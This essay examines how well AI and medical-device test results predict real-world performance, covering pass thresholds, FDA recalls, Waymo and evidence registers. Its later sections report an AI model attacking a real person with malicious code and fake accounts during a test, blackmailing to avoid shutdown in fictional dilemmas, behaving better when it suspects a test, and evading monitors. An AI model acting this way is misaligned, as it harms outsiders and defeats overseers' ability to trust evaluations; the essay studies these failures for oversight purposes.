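A fixed limit is most useful when a company badly wants to make an exception. OpenAI had no published limit when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a planned launch, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and competing with Anthropic for customers. Another company under the same pressure might decide that its model was close enough. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If each company accepts a little more risk because its rivals do, standards can fall across the industry.

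Judgement works better than fixed thresholds when nobody anticipated the problem or the test is no longer informative. A perfect score on a leaked benchmark couldn't show how dangerous GPT-6 Astra was, so OpenAI needed experts to investigate further. METR likewise had to judge whether Anthropic's methods could have detected a serious problem, because a report could meet every listed limit even if the methods behind it couldn't.

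These decisions suggest using fixed numerical limits as minimum requirements. A company could not release a model that missed a published limit, but it could still reject one that met them all. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra as it did, but it would also have had to show in November that GPT-6.2 Astra met the limit for inaccurate reports.

The same approach could address part of METR's concern about Anthropic. The company could plant examples of a model misbehaving in its ordinary work and require its monitors to catch a minimum share of them. These examples would be much like Kaur's positive controls for red teams. They may be easier to spot than real misbehavior, so METR would still have to judge how realistic they were.

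A pass threshold does little good if it is as loose as xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty, so a company should have to explain how much harm it expects from a model that only just passes. A company will also sometimes set a limit too strictly and withhold a useful model. It should be able to loosen that limit, but should publish the new one and the reason for it before testing the next model.

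## After authorization: whether passing predicted performance in use

A system that passed its tests can still perform badly in use. The tests may have left out conditions that matter, the system may have changed since, or it may behave differently during testing. Medicine has some of the best evidence on how well test results predict performance in use, because the FDA has authorized AI devices since 1995 and keeps public records of those that manufacturers later recalled.

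### Recalls of medical AI

For AI medical devices, passing was often weak evidence of performance in use. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the usual route to market requires only "substantial equivalence" to an existing product. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found reports of a clinical performance study for only half of the devices, and 2% of those studies were randomized trials.

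Some AI medical devices reach the market with clinical evidence and others without it, which lets researchers compare the two groups. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once. After adjusting for manufacturer type, year and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause.

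Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The large raw gap in recalls shrinks after adjustment. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, Ren and colleagues estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Devices with no information had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall at any given time, but the interval runs from 16% lower to more than three times as high. Part of the raw gap may reflect the kind of device, since manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone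 software.

The adjustment may also hide some of the effect of poor testing. It holds constant the problems that people reported after a device went on sale, and poor testing may lead to those problems.

Neither study shows that better testing would have prevented the recalls. A company that pays for a clinical study may be more careful in other ways. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch quickly. The companies may also sell more units, which gives more people a chance to notice a fault.

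### A sepsis warning tool in a new hospital

A device can perform poorly for years without a recall, so it helps to measure performance directly. Wong, Otles and colleagues did this in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They studied a tool that hospitals across the US were already using to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool's developer, the medical records company Epic, had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

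The researchers checked the tool's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At a cutoff within Epic's recommended range, the tool raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. A hospital that required an AUC of at least 0.75 would have accepted the tool based on Epic's figures but rejected it based on the Michigan results.

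Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the tool before using it, but the AUC covers every cutoff, so choosing a different one couldn't have prevented the drop in AUC. Epic had developed the tool on records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and Michigan's patients and record-keeping may have differed from theirs. The study covers only one institution, so the tool may work better elsewhere. Still, the drop is a good reason for a hospital to test a tool on its own past records before putting it into use, much as the IDx-DR trial tested that system in ordinary clinics.

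### Waymo's average and its freeway ban

Driverless cars show that a system can do very well on average and still fail in a way that a regulator won't accept. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). California barred those cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

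The incident didn't count against Waymo's average, because Waymo says that it caused no collisions or injuries. Even real crashes of this kind might barely have changed the figure. Suppose the cars have 18% of the human injury rate on ordinary trips. On one trip in 10,000, the car meets a freeway closure, where it is 100 times as likely to injure someone as a human driver is on an average trip. Its overall rate, as a share of the human one, is then

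0.9999 × 0.18 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.19.

Waymo could truthfully report 81% fewer injury crashes even if road workers faced a danger that no regulator would accept. The cars also share software, so one fault can affect many of them at once. Human drivers are less likely to all make the same mistake at the same road closure.

California banned the cars only from freeways and let them continue on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo itself paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. If the cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban puts some passengers at greater risk, because they will now make those journeys with a human driver. But an average over all roads doesn't establish how safe the cars are on freeways, so the regulator would need separate freeway figures to weigh that risk.

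### When a change makes evidence expire

Test results also lose value when the system changes. Srivastava proposes an Evidence Validity Register to keep track of this. For each piece of evidence, the agency records the exact configuration tested, the date, the owner, and a date for review. It also records which components the result depends on, and whether each dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral. The effect of a change then depends on its size:

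| Size of the change | If the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for retest can support the existing authorization until a stated deadline, but can't justify giving the system more authority. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved, and the authorizing official has to reconsider the decision.

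Suppose the benefits agency replaces the model inside its assistant with a very different one. The test of 1,000 housing questions depends critically on the model, so its result is invalid. A test of the permission check, which runs outside the model, may depend on the model only peripherally, in which case a review is enough. If the agency corrects a typing error in the assistant's instructions, neither test has to be repeated in full.

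Evidence can expire even if nobody changes anything. Srivastava suggests that authorizations last at most 90 days for the riskiest uses and a year for the least risky, and never outlast the evidence they depend on. Both limits are much shorter than the three years CMS usually allows. They are illustrative defaults, and nobody has tested whether they prevent harm.

The register works only if the agency lists the right dependencies. When Anthropic's safeguards began passing some requests to an older model, hijacking became easier. A register that didn't connect the change in routing to hijacking would still have listed the old robustness result as valid. Small changes can also add up. The chatbot that Paul and Nandy studied made up more answers as its document collection was repeatedly rebuilt, yet each rebuild might have counted as a patch. Srivastava acknowledges that the register doesn't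 model this and advises organizations to set a limit on accumulated changes.

### Changes approved in advance

The FDA already has a scheme for one part of this problem, changes made to a device after authorization. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on using it for AI devices two years later. A developer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as each one passes the tests in the plan and the device keeps the same intended use.

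R-BED's register shows how much of the old evidence still applies after a change, whereas the FDA's plan specifies in advance what new evidence will be enough. Specifying this in advance makes it harder for a developer to choose an easier threshold after seeing how an update performs. But the plan covers only changes that the developer foresaw. If a supplier unexpectedly withdraws a model, a register is more useful because it shows which results the agency can no longer rely on.

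An agency could approve some changes to an AI system in advance and require a new authorization for others. For example, a benefits agency might approve weekly updates to its assistant's guidance pages in advance, as long as each new version passes a fixed test on questions the developers haven't seen. Letting the assistant open cases would still require a new authorization.

### Replaying an attack on a real person

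An unchanged system can also behave differently in a test than in use. A good test of what a model says may not predict what it does, even in another test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. The institute says no harm resulted.

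The model had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped it. They replayed the run in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of their work so far, and the researchers added to this summary up to 16 facts suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

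The model continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 facts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Yet once the summary contained about four of the facts, the model usually said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Six of the seven models in this comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. The gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the target was real.

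An agency that tested such a model by asking it about the rules could therefore get excellent answers and learn little about how it would behave on a long task. The agency would have to let the model carry out the task, with the tools it will have once deployed, and check what it did.

### Models that recognize the test

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an opportunity to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to one, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it held back:

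| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
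| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last four models would pass with a limit of 5%. GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly refrained from attacking when it predicted that the attack would fail. A more capable model with the same tendencies might find an attack that works, and the rates for OpenAI's two later models are higher.

The later Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also considered much more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the later models are better behaved or just better at recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

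A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and attacks at a rate r when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share a of the test runs, the measured rate is

(1 − a) · r.

If a model suspects a test in 90% of test runs and never fails in those runs, a measured failure rate of 0.5% means that it fails in 5% of the runs where it doesn't suspect one. The model would pass a 1% limit in the test and exceed it fivefold in use, assuming that it never suspected a test there. If it suspected a test in every test run, the result would provide no information about its failure rate when it doesn't suspect one.

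A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated can also behave worse, because it may assume that nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do in a real exercise. An official still shouldn't dismiss the result, because models can mistake real settings for simulated ones. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling that person simulated, and OpenAI has found that its models mistake ordinary internal work for a simulation in about 0.76% of cases. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing around it is real.

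Developers could report how much awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic found signs that such awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company gave little indication of whether this made the results look better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic could start by publishing separate failure rates for transcripts with and without those signs. The comparison would be imperfect, because the scenarios most likely to elicit misbehaviour may also be the most likely to make a model suspect a test.

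### Training towards the test

A developer can also weaken a test by training the model on similar cases, even if none of the test cases leak. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their test put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of cases.

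The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI did the right thing, but this lowered its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on these similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered other situations.

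In another approach, the researchers trained the model on conversations in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. This improved the test score just as much with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audits. If an agency had required a rate below 5%, models trained either way could have passed, but only the advice training came with evidence of better behaviour outside the test.

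Anthropic trained the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the lookalike dilemmas. The model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations very different from those dilemmas it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The audits are tests too, so they can't prove that the advice training works in ordinary use. An official can still ask whether the developer trained on cases like those in the test, and give more weight to results from different kinds of cases.

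### What monitoring adds and what it misses

Once a system is in use, monitoring can reveal problems that testers didn't think of. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 AI devices with reports of usage problems, such as people using the software in ways the manufacturer didn't expect. Testing the software alone would probably not have revealed these usage problems.

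Use also provides far more cases than a test can. If a particular failure had never occurred in Waymo's 270 million miles, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate would be about one in 90 million miles. That bound assumes the same software and similar roads throughout, so it would be less reliable after an update or in a new city.

But field data include only the failures that somebody notices and records. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no problem report in the FDA's database and no safety notice in any of 18 European countries. If one in 20 people complained when the benefits agency's assistant wrongly opened a case, the agency's trigger of ten complaints a week would correspond to about 200 such errors a week. A claimant whom the assistant wrongly tells not to apply may never find out, and so never complain.

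Searching records can miss serious incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. It missed a fourth, from January, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts, and found it only while preparing files for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Automated monitors can also miss misbehaviour when a model's reasoning makes its actions look legitimate. For this reason, Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents.

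Detecting a failure prevents harm only if someone can act in time. Srivastava multiplies the chance of detecting a failure by the chance of responding in time and the chance that the response works. If these are 80%, 50% and 90%, monitoring stops 36% of failures before they do harm, assuming it catches harmful failures as often as harmless ones. An agency might prevent more harm by responding faster than by improving detection.

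The benefits agency could have experts check a random sample of 300 answers each month to find errors that nobody reports. If accuracy fell from 93% to 85%, the sample would almost certainly show it, but a fall of one percentage point would usually go unnoticed. If the assistant mishandled one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 300 would include such a case only about 3% of the time. For harms that rare, the agency has to rely mainly on limits to what the assistant can do.
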